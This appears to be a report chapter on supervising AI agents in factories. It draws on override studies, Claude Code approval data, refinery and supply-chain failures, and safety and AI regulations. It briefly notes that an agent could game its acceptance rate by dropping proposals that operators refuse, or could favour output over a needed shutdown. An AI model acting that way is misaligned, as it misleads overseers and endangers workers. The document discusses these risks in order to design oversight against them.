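In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm told them which box to use for each order, which items to put in it and in what sequence. The workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of overrides. Some workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others couldn't or didn't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, for example when the items fitted the box only in one awkward arrangement. A log would record both as overrides, although the first is a reason to improve the algorithm's data and the second is a reason to simplify the instructions.

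The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the model flagged, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% with the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. The percentage reduction in packing time across the whole warehouse would be smaller, since most packages weren't in this group.

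A factory scheduler could use the same method. If crews never start a colour change in the last half hour of a shift, a schedule that allows for this is better than one that is faster only in theory. The method is riskier where people depart from a recommendation for a good reason that nobody has recorded. An agent that learns which proposals operators refuse could stop making them without learning why they were wrong, and its acceptance rate would rise either way.

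Company records can also miss overrides that change only an order's timing. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with an automatic ordering system in which store managers constantly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it hadn't. If a buyer in the pipe plant accepts a resin order four days late, a log that records only "accepted" or "refused" will show the order as accepted and omit the delay.

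### Few studies from factories

Much less evidence comes from production planning and scheduling. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research since 2000 on how people and planning systems work together. The search found 59,404 publications on production planning, of which 856 discussed the role of people. Screening these and following citations produced 24 relevant papers. The review classifies only one of these as a field experiment and nine as purely conceptual. It doesn't cover maintenance.

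One of the 24 measured overrides directly. In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared planners' decisions with those proposed by a material requirements planning (MRP) system, which calculates which materials a production schedule needs and when. They chose a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, so an obviously unsuitable model couldn't explain the disagreement. The planners still "systematically and largely" neglected the recommendations, more so when the planning problem was more complex.

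This is strong evidence against assuming that people in factories accept whatever software proposes, but it doesn't show whether the planners' own decisions were better. In complex cases, the planners may have had information that the system lacked, or they may not have understood how it reached its recommendations. Azani and colleagues report that Fransoo and Wiers mainly blame missing information, and suggest that planners could change the system's parameters instead of its final plan. The spare-parts merchants did something similar when they changed the forecast.

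*Analysis of production planning in a global manufacturing company with process mining* shows how a company could begin to study this itself. Process mining reconstructs how work was done from the timestamped entries in business software. At this manufacturer, it revealed repeated changes to the dates and production lines of planned orders, which could leave materials allocated to the wrong jobs. The study covered only one company, and the logs don't record which changes were necessary. The pipe plant could use the same kind of log to find out which of the agent's schedules people rewrite, and then ask them why.

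A review by Azani and colleagues describes a 2021 case study by Fildes and Goodwin in which managers kept using a poor forecasting system because they could overwrite its suggestions. The review also describes a laboratory experiment by Goodwin in which people made better use of a statistical forecast when they had to give a reason for each change. A plant that asks operators why they override the agent would also learn whether they keep correcting the same fault.

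### Approval as users gain experience

Most of these studies concern software that calculates a forecast, an order or a plan. The largest public record of people supervising language-model agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic analysed use of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, users must approve each action the agent takes, but they can choose to let it proceed without asking.

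Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the more experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

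The interruptions are weak evidence that people catch errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The model itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Anthropic does not report how many of the actions that users approved or let pass were wrong.

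The rise in automatic approval may also overstate how much individual users changed. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that part of the rise may only reflect users changing a default setting they disliked.

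These results come overwhelmingly from software work, and Anthropic warns that they may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, so they can skip the approval and still catch a mistake later. A plant can often correct a wrong set point after changing it, but it can rarely undo a mistaken purchase order.

One finding probably does carry over, because it concerns the number of steps. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as steps multiply, so people may be checking the hardest work least. The supervisor in the pipe plant will be in the same position when an agent resequences a whole week.

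### Reading an acceptance rate

Suppose two pipe plants each run an agent in advisory mode for a year. Each agent makes 1,000 proposals, and the operators at each plant accept 970. The managers conclude that a 97% acceptance rate justifies closed-loop mode. The invented figures below show what could produce that rate.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 18 | 10 |
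| Good proposals refused | 12 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong changes carried out | 2 | 90 |

Plant A has a good agent and careful reviewers, while plant B has a poor agent and reviewers who accept nearly everything. Reviewers reduce the number of wrong changes carried out from 20 to 2 at plant A and from 100 to 90 at plant B. They prevent more errors at the plant with the better agent, but the company can't tell from the acceptance rate how good the agent is or how many errors the reviewers prevent.

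The reason is that the rate mixes three quantities from the earlier calculation for an approval gate: the error rate $p$, the share $q$ of wrong proposals that reviewers stop, and the share $f$ of good ones they refuse. The acceptance rate is

$$A=1-pq-(1-p)f$$

Many combinations of $p$, $q$ and $f$ give the same $A$. A low rate is just as ambiguous, as the planners studied by Fransoo and Wiers show.

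A rising acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose that a year earlier, plant B's reviewers had stopped 80 of the 100 wrong proposals and refused the same 20 good ones, for an acceptance rate of 90%. The rise to 97% would make the agent look better, although the agent had not changed and the number of wrong changes had risen from 20 to 90.

A company can accept most of its software's recommendations even when they are poor. The retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied left about nine in ten forecasts unchanged, or tens of thousands in total. The average error of those forecasts was 19.3%, while simply repeating the previous week's sales would have given 17.5%.

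Checking whether accepted proposals were right can distinguish the two plants. If engineers investigated 100 randomly chosen accepted proposals, they would expect to find about nine wrong ones at plant B. At plant A, there is roughly an 80% chance that they would find none. It isn't always obvious afterwards whether a proposal was right. For example, a pump that runs smoothly after its bearing is replaced may not have needed the repair. A technician can find out by inspecting the old bearing, if the plant has kept it.

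Deliberately planted errors measure $q$ directly, and combining both methods gives the rest. If $w$ is the share of accepted proposals that turn out to be wrong, then

$$p=\frac{wA}{1-q}$$

At plant B, $w$ is 90 out of 970, or 9.3%, and reviewers would catch about 10% of planted errors if those errors resembled the agent's real ones. The formula gives $p=0.093\times0.97/0.9$, or 10%, which is the true error rate. The managers could then calculate $f$ from the acceptance rate.

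Refused proposals remain the hardest to judge because the plant never sees what they would have done. The car-parts retailer solved this by following its software's recommendations in some stores, whatever the merchants thought. A plant could similarly carry out a random few of the refused proposals that are cheap and safe to test, such as a small change to the order of two jobs, and compare the results. It couldn't do this with a refused increase in barrel pressure, so the record will stay incomplete for the most dangerous actions however long the agent runs.

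## Accidents and failed planning systems

Accident investigations cover some of the dangerous actions that no plant would test on purpose. Official investigations and company filings describe three failures in which plant or supply-chain data led to harmful decisions: explosions at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, and Nike's trouble with new planning software in 2000. None involved a modern AI agent. People ran the refineries using ordinary instruments and control screens, and Nike used conventional planning software. But an agent would use the same kinds of data and write to the same kinds of systems.

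### Texas City: a reading that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires in Texas City killed 15 people, injured another 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The most detailed account is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Its level transmitter, the sensor that reported how much liquid the tower held, covered only a five-foot span near the bottom and could not measure the level once it rose above about nine feet.

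The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 am. One alarm sounded at 3:09, when the reading reached 72%. A separate backup alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but it didn't, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped filling at 99%, although the procedure called for 50%. Operators commonly filled past the required level because the level usually dropped during a startup, and losing the flow from the bottom of the tower would have shut down the furnace.

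The day shift resumed filling the tower at 9:51 am. The board operator, who ran the unit from the central control room, kept the outlet valve closed because he understood that he was not to send the heavy product to storage. The written procedure required the valve to be open under automatic control. For the next three hours, liquid went into the tower and little or none came out.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level, calculated afterwards |
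|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 am | 99% | 9.0 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 am | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading probably fell because the liquid was heating up. The CSB calculated that a submerged transmitter's output depends on the density of the liquid around it, and liquid becomes less dense as it warms. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false trend looked normal.

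At 12:41 pm the pressure rose. The crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, so they vented the tower and cut the fuel to the furnace. The operator was also worried that nothing was leaving the tower, so he opened the outlet valve. This was the right correction, but it came too late and briefly made things worse. The hot liquid flowing out warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which made the liquid in the tower heat and expand faster.

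At 1:14 pm, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves, which discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The operator noticed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded, and he continued to treat the problem as trapped gas. That alarm had failed too, and investigators later found corrosion and a hole in its float. Liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour ignited at 1:20 pm, probably because of a diesel truck idling nearby.

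#### Contradictory data

The control system already held enough information to show that something was wrong. If $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are the flows into and out of the tower, the amount of liquid in it, $V$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{out}}$$

At 10:10 am the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out. The outflow reading was wrong, because the valve was shut. Even with that error, the readings implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour, while its level appeared to fall. At those rates, nearly 1,900 barrels would have been unaccounted for by 12:59 pm, when the outflow actually began.

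The operator could easily miss this, because the screen he was using showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. A program that compared the two flows with the level could have raised an alarm hours before the explosion. A simple range check would have found nothing, as in the Korean drying plant.

An agent could have made the comparison if engineers had given it data on both flows and a reason to check them. It might also have found the maintenance request for the transmitter, which operators had reported as inaccurate. Supervisors had put off the repair until after the startup because they thought there was too little time.

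Other records would have misled an agent. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, and then initialled the step as complete. A supervisor also signed a statement that all the control valves worked, despite knowing that one didn't move. An agent that relied on the startup checklist would have concluded that the alarms worked, and might have taken their silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. The signatures were also a kind of approval gate, but they didn't stop the startup.

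#### What would have stopped it

The surest safeguard would have been a separate device that automatically cut off the feed when the liquid level was high, whatever the transmitter showed. The tower had no such device. Connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off released vapour, would have made a release less dangerous. Moving the temporary trailers away from the unit would have saved lives, since everyone who died was in or near them.

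People might also have caught the error in better conditions. The operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. An earlier staffing review had recommended a second board operator for startups, but BP didn't assign one. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left for a family emergency at 10:47 am, and nobody replaced him.

The CSB warns against explaining the accident only by the broken instrument or the actions of the person nearest to it, because BP's cost-cutting and neglected maintenance were underlying causes of both. The same warning would apply to an accident involving an agent, since a mistake by the model wouldn't explain why the plant had no working backup.

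At Texas City, a believable reading was wrong, and it moved the way an experienced operator would expect. An agent trained on records of normal startups could learn to expect the same movement. A person closed the valve, though, so the case doesn't show how often an agent would make the same choice.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms and a valve shown as open

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the main failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and had not maintained its equipment and instruments adequately. During the emergency, so many alarms sounded that operators responded less effectively, and their screens gave no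 overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

A false valve status is more dangerous for an agent than a missing one, because it leads the agent to rule out the correct diagnosis. Suppose a vessel is running low because the valve feeding it has stuck shut. If the valve's status is reported as open, the agent may increase the flow from further upstream and send more liquid towards the blockage. As with Pakala and Diedrich's water tank, the plant would need a flow measurement to reveal the problem.

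Alarm floods are the best argument in this case for giving operators software help. If ten alarms arrive every minute and an operator needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one, two operators can handle only four a minute, and 60 alarms are waiting after ten minutes. An agent could read all of them and group those with a common cause. But if it relied on the false valve status, it might group them around the wrong cause and give the operators a convincing but mistaken explanation instead of a confusing list.

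An agent that needs approval for its actions can make an alarm flood worse, since each request adds a message that operators may overlook, as some participants did in a simulated formaldehyde plant. A plant could hold back the agent's routine proposals, such as a new job sequence, whenever the alarm rate passes a fixed limit.

The people at Milford Haven chose to keep the unit running, and an agent whose score depends on output would have a similar incentive. The conditions for a shutdown should therefore be fixed outside the agent, preferably in the safety instrumented system.

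An assessment of the modification might have revealed the danger before the emergency. Plants call this kind of formal review "management of change", and it covers changes to equipment, procedures or operating limits. Connecting an agent to the controls or widening its action limits is such a change. The CSB found a related weakness at Texas City, where BP didn't properly assess how changes to staff, policies and organisation could affect safety.

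### Nike: duplicate and missing orders

Nike's planning system failed gradually. In 1999 the company began installing software from i2 Technologies to predict demand and plan what its contract factories in Asia should make. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, Nike connected i2's programs to its old systems instead of waiting for the new ERP system it was also preparing. The programs for demand and supply followed different business rules and stored data in different formats.

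Part of this account comes from a shareholder lawsuit, so it includes allegations. The court documents describe software that ignored some orders, duplicated others, and deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to produce. Factories received far too many orders for the Air Garnett basketball shoe, while orders for Air Jordans disappeared. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* adds an explanation from Nike's spokesmen that some orders had gone into both the old and the new system.

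This was therefore only partly a forecasting failure. Poor predictions may have contributed, but even with a perfect forecast, factories would have made the wrong shoes if the software lost some orders and sent others twice. A better model would have improved the predictions, but preventing lost and duplicated orders required better record-keeping.

#### The cost

Nike said it had solved the problems by November 2000, but the financial effects appeared later. In a press release filed with its *Form 8-K* (2001) on 26 February, Nike cut its forecast for quarterly earnings from 50 to 55 cents a share to 34 to 38 cents. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the quarter's shoe sales would be $80 million to $100 million lower. Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001) showed that quarterly net income fell 33% from a year earlier and US footwear revenue fell 15%.

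The software didn't cause all of that decline. The company also blamed weaker demand for mid-priced shoes and a weak euro, and its chairman, Philip Knight, said it had already expected a flat quarter. The cut in expected earnings is a better guide to the software's effect than the fall from the previous year, because the earlier forecast allowed for some of this weakness. The midpoint fell by 16.5 cents, or about $45 million across roughly 275 million shares, though some of that may have had other causes. Supply & Demand Chain Executive put the possible lost profit from the overproduced shoes at up to $15 million for the quarter.

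Nike's total US inventory gave little sign of trouble, falling in value from $736.5 million in May 2000 to $721.5 million in February 2001, according to the company. These figures include clothing and equipment, so they don't show how much footwear stock changed. In a total, a surplus of one shoe can offset a shortage of another, so a limit on total spending or stock might not have revealed either. A purchasing agent needs limits for individual products as well as for its overall budget.

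The excess stock took much longer to clear than the software took to fix, because the repair didn't undo orders the program had already sent to the factories. In its annual report, Nike expected to keep selling off the excess through November 2001, the end of the first half of its next financial year and a year after the company said it had fixed the software.

#### Disputed causes and possible safeguards

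The two companies gave different accounts of who was at fault. Sanjiv Sidhu, i2's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that Nike hadn't followed his company's advice, but accepted part of the blame because i2's engineers had run the implementation team. Nike told CIO that the software was slow, had bugs and fitted poorly with its other systems, and that planners had too little training before it went live. A Nike executive also admitted that the project had seemed easy because it was small compared with the new ERP system. Nike said the i2 system cost $10 million of the $500 million for the whole supply-chain programme, although some observers thought the system cost more.

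CIO argues that Nike's deeper mistake was buying demand-forecasting software at all, since Nike persuades retailers to order six months ahead. But the same article gives Nike's manufacturing cycle as nine months. If both figures are right, Nike has to make some decisions about three months before retailers' orders arrive, and it needs a forecast for those.

Simple checks would have caught many of the errors described in the court documents. If each order has a unique number, the factory's system can reject a second copy. Comparing what planners requested, what the software sent and what each factory confirmed every day would reveal missing orders. Nike could also have run the new programs in shadow mode alongside the old ones, or started with a small product range.

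In spring 2001, Nike moved its short- and medium-range footwear planning into the ERP system, which relied more on actual orders. Planners now check whether the computer models' results make sense. They trust the models more for reliable sellers and their own judgement more for new or volatile products, much as the experiment at the car-parts retailer would suggest.

This case is the closest of the three to an agent that acts on its own recommendations, because faulty software output became orders at other companies. But testers can usually reproduce a fault in conventional software, while a language-model agent may duplicate one order in 500 and then handle that same order correctly when a tester repeats it.

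### Why a short list of incidents wouldn't show safety

Reports of AI systems that wrongly changed production, maintenance, quality or ordering would be more directly relevant than these older cases. But if such reports were rare, that would be weak evidence of safety, because few agents yet have the authority to make changes.

Serious failures are also much more likely than minor ones to become public. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people, and Nike's losses were large enough to affect its reported earnings. If the pipe plant's agent spoiled a batch of pipe or ordered resin twice, the plant would usually have no general duty to tell anyone outside the company.

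Companies can overlook warnings even in their own records. Before the explosion at Texas City, the same stack had eight serious releases of flammable material, and most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them. BP was reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which measured a different kind of risk.

The number of published incidents depends on three quantities. If agents make $N$ changes a year, a share $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong, and a share $\rho$ of the wrong ones become public, the expected number of published cases is

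$$n=N\varepsilon\rho$$

Suppose 200 agents each make 1,000 changes a year, 1% of the changes are wrong, and one error in 1,000 becomes public. The agents would make 2,000 wrong changes a year, but on average only two would become public. If errors become public independently of one another, there is about a 14% chance that none will in a given year. If the error rate were ten times lower and each error were ten times more likely to become public, the average number of public cases would be the same.

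Plants may also record some incidents under other causes, so a search for "AI" would miss them. If an agent acts on a faulty reading, the plant may record a sensor failure, and if an operator approved the action, it may record human error.

Calculating a failure rate requires data on ordinary operation as well as on failures. In 1996, Amoco analysed 15 years of operating data and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running. Accident reports alone could not have produced that comparison. A complete log of an agent's changes, combined with random checks of those changes, would supply both kinds of data.

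Case reports can also make a common practice look like a sufficient cause. The Texas City crew heated the tower faster and further than the procedure allowed. But most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had also departed from the procedure, and none had ended in a disaster like this one. The practice could still have raised the risk. Nineteen startups are too few to detect even a very serious increase, such as from one explosion in 10,000 startups to one in 1,000.

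Accident reports are useful for testing agents. Engineers could give an agent the flows, the falling level reading, the silent alarms and the signed checklist from the Texas City refinery accident, and see whether it stopped the feed. The published report may be in a language model's training data, so they should change the equipment and the numbers first.

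## What regulators, standards bodies and model developers require

Lawmakers and standards bodies wrote most of the rules that apply to a factory agent before such agents existed. Those rules mainly cover hazards, machines and changes to the plant, regardless of whether a person or software made the decision. The most direct official advice about the software itself is voluntary.

### Advice from nine cyber agencies

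CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and built it on four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in operational technology, and teach staff to check its output.
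2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Establish governance, which includes deciding who is responsible for what and testing the system away from production first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people notice a failure and the plant can run without the AI.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety. Under this advice, a language model shouldn't decide whether rising pressure in the pipe plant's extruder calls for a shutdown, but it could recommend a new order of jobs. Lowering the extruder speed is harder to classify, because it is a production decision that becomes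 a safety decision if the pressure changes unexpectedly.

Their advice on human approval is less strict. They recommend limiting AI's active control "without a human in the loop", for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. If the software only recommends, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They warn that if it acts, a problem can escalate before operators notice, and they suggest setting points at which a person must step in, which a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger. In the pipe plant, the agent might lower the speed by itself during steady running but have to ask the operator whenever two vibration sensors disagree.

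The agencies also want the plant to be able to run without the AI. The owner should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and include AI failures in the incident plan. The AI's actions should be logged under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Contracts should let the operator switch off a vendor's AI features.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access back in. This suits advisory agents much better than closed-loop ones, which need some inbound access to write set points. NAMUR's verification of request, under which an outside program can only request a change, is a reasonable compromise.

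The agencies say human oversight helps catch errors and keeps people trained for emergencies. The life-support experiments support this only in part, because people who approved the aid's actions missed some errors and got less practice at manual control. The agencies address that weakness better when they advise training staff to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong.

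### Management of change under US law

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a binding US rule published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers only processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids. The pipe plant probably falls outside the rule because it melts solid pellets. The supplier that makes those pellets from flammable gas is probably covered, so this example assumes a similar agent helps run the supplier's reactor.

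The supplier must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before each change, the procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating procedures, how long it will last, and who has to authorise it. The supplier must also inform and train the affected workers before starting up the changed process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

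Routine set-point moves usually need no such review, because the employer has already analysed the range they fall in. The rule requires written safe limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure, and an evaluation of what happens outside them. A non-binding appendix says that operators need flexibility to work within these limits, and that operating outside them requires review and approval. If the reactor's limits are 180 and 200 °C, the agent can move it from 188 to 192 °C without a review, but not to 203 °C.

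However, the same appendix also lists changes in production rate, and changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality, as changes in technology. Read literally, that would cover nearly everything an optimiser does. The more workable reading is that such a change needs review when it takes the process outside its established limits or requires new ones. Even so, an agent could choose a temperature and a pressure that are each within limits but that operators have never combined. If the hazard analysis didn't consider that combination, the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

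#### Write access as a change

The rule doesn't mention agents, but it is best to treat giving one write access as a change that needs review. The appendix counts "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as equipment changes. If operators no longer enter the set points, the operating procedures change too. The review would happen once, when the supplier connects the agent, and would cover its action limits, its fallback and the training of the people who supervise it. The agent could then change set points within those limits without further review, but widening the limits would require a new one.

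The supplier should treat a new underlying language model as a change, not a replacement in kind, unless it has a specification detailed enough to test the model against. A new bearing is a replacement in kind if its dimensions and load rating match the specification. But if the agent's specification requires only that a language model recommend temperatures, almost any model satisfies it, including one that behaves quite differently.

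Temporary changes also need review. According to the appendix, they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a monitored time limit. The forgotten end time on the pipe plant's slowdown is an example of this problem.

#### Repairs and shutdowns

Maintenance orders often qualify for the exception for replacements in kind. OSHA (2006), the US workplace-safety regulator, confirmed in an interpretation letter that an employer needn't document such a replacement under the management-of-change paragraph, although it must keep its information about the equipment. In OSHA's scenario, a maintenance manager or engineer had reviewed the repair and decided that it qualified. An agent could wrongly treat a bearing of the right size but too low a temperature rating as a replacement in kind, and the plant would then skip the review that might have caught the mistake. A list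 of approved parts, enforced outside the agent, would prevent most such errors.

Two other duties limit what an agent can do in a covered plant. Employers must fix equipment that is outside acceptable limits before using it further, or in a safe and timely manner if they take the necessary precautions meanwhile. An agent therefore can't postpone a repair just because an order is urgent. Employers must also assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", though an automatic trip can still stop the process.

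### The functional-safety standard

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It isn't a law, but the US rule requires employers to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice, and engineers commonly look to this standard for that practice. The standard leaves production decisions to the company but requires it to identify each hazard, decide how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and show that the function achieves that reduction.

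If a hazard calls on the safety function $d$ times a year, and the function fails with probability $P$ each time, the expected number of accidents a year is

$$f=d\,P$$

The standard sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For functions that act at most about once a year, level 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, level 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on by factors of ten.

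An agent that runs as part of ordinary control gets little credit in this calculation. Unless a control system meets the standard's requirements for safety systems, engineers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and they may not claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten. A company therefore can't justify removing the automatic pressure trip by pointing to an agent's good record of avoiding high pressure.

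The company must also compare how often each safety function is needed with the rate its engineers assumed. If an agent drives the reactor closer to its limits and the pressure trip is needed ten times as often as expected, the trip must be a tenth as likely to fail each time it is needed to keep the risk the same. A trip that fails once in 200 demands would have to fail only once in 2,000, which means moving from level 2 to level 3. Tightening the agent's action limits would usually be cheaper.

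Makers of factory machines such as extruders generally work to other functional-safety standards, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A factory agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product or because of how the company uses it.

The safety-component route applies to products that certain EU product laws require an independent body to assess. The Act as adopted in 2024 defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The second half of that definition is broad. An agent that only adjusts production might meet it if a bad set point could burst a fitting. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, clarified the scope of safety components, according to the August edition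 of Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The October edition reports, in connection with medical devices, that the European Commission has since consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. Companies with borderline agents should wait for those guidelines before relying on their own reading.

An agent can also be high-risk because of how it is used, which is easier to overlook. Among other things, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. An agent that sequences the pipe plant's jobs by resin, colour and delivery date does neither. But if it gives the difficult colour changes to whichever operator has been fastest over the past month, it is allocating work based on individual behaviour. *AI Omnibus deal*, a critique by the European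 digital-rights group EDRi, points out that the Act lets providers decide that some systems in high-risk areas aren't high-risk. They can't do this for systems that profile people, and an agent that ranks operators by speed probably would be profiling them.

#### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

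None of this requires every agent to get approval before it acts. An agent that acts first and then informs its supervisor could comply if the supervisor has enough time and information to reverse the change. Under the article, oversight should be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, so an agent that issues one shift plan a day would need different oversight from one that reassigns workers every few minutes.

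The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, as the life-support experiments showed when people followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. A provider that takes the article seriously would also test whether overseers catch errors, though the article doesn't explicitly require it.

#### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk products by 12 months. The table lists the new dates, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the date for the EU's new Machinery Regulation.

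| Rule | Applies from | Example in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | A new machine with a safety function based on machine learning |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | An agent that assigns jobs by each worker's past speed |
| AI Act, high-risk products in Section A | 2 August 2028 | An AI safety component in pressure equipment |

For factories, the treatment of machinery matters more than the delay. The Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Most of them don't apply directly to products in Section B, but the EU is supposed to take them into account when it writes rules for that sector. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, which reduces machinery's AI Act obligations. As a result, not every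 AI safety component in a machine will have to meet Article 14 by August 2028. The machinery change leaves the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres in Section A.

EDRi objects that this pushes AI in machinery towards sector rules and away from requirements common to all high-risk AI. In May, before the final adoption, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers on the same shift. It said that until harmonised standards are available, they must assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. Whether workers lose protection depends on what the machinery rules require instead.

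#### The Machinery Regulation

These demands are substantial, but they fall mainly on the machine's manufacturer. An independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", though it is debatable whether a model that stays fixed after training counts as self-evolving. Control systems designed to operate with varying autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software that makes safety-related decisions must record data about them, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

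A company that adds an agent to an existing extruder takes on the maker's duties if the addition is a "substantial modification". Broadly, this means a change that the maker didn't plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Adding an agent that changes the speed through the extruder's normal interface, within the maker's range, probably wouldn't count, but adding one that overrides the link between the extruder and its guard might. Either way, the company remains responsible under workplace-safety law for using the machine safely.

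### Medicines: a stricter draft

The strictest text on language models is *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft for drug manufacturing on which the European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted jointly. It would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, and it covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it would allow only models that don't change during operation and always give the same output for the same input. Language models "should not be used" there. They could be used for less critical work if qualified staff are always responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

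The reasoning comes from how drug makers validate equipment. They test it, approve it, and then rely on it to keep behaving as it did in the test. A model that may answer differently the next time breaks that link. Repeatability doesn't make a model right, however, since a fixed model can misclassify the same defective tablet every time. The draft therefore adds requirements that would suit other factories too:

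- The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs.
- Developers of the model must not have had access to the test data, which must include rare cases as well as common ones.
- The company must consider whether a model with very low confidence should answer "undecided" instead of guessing.
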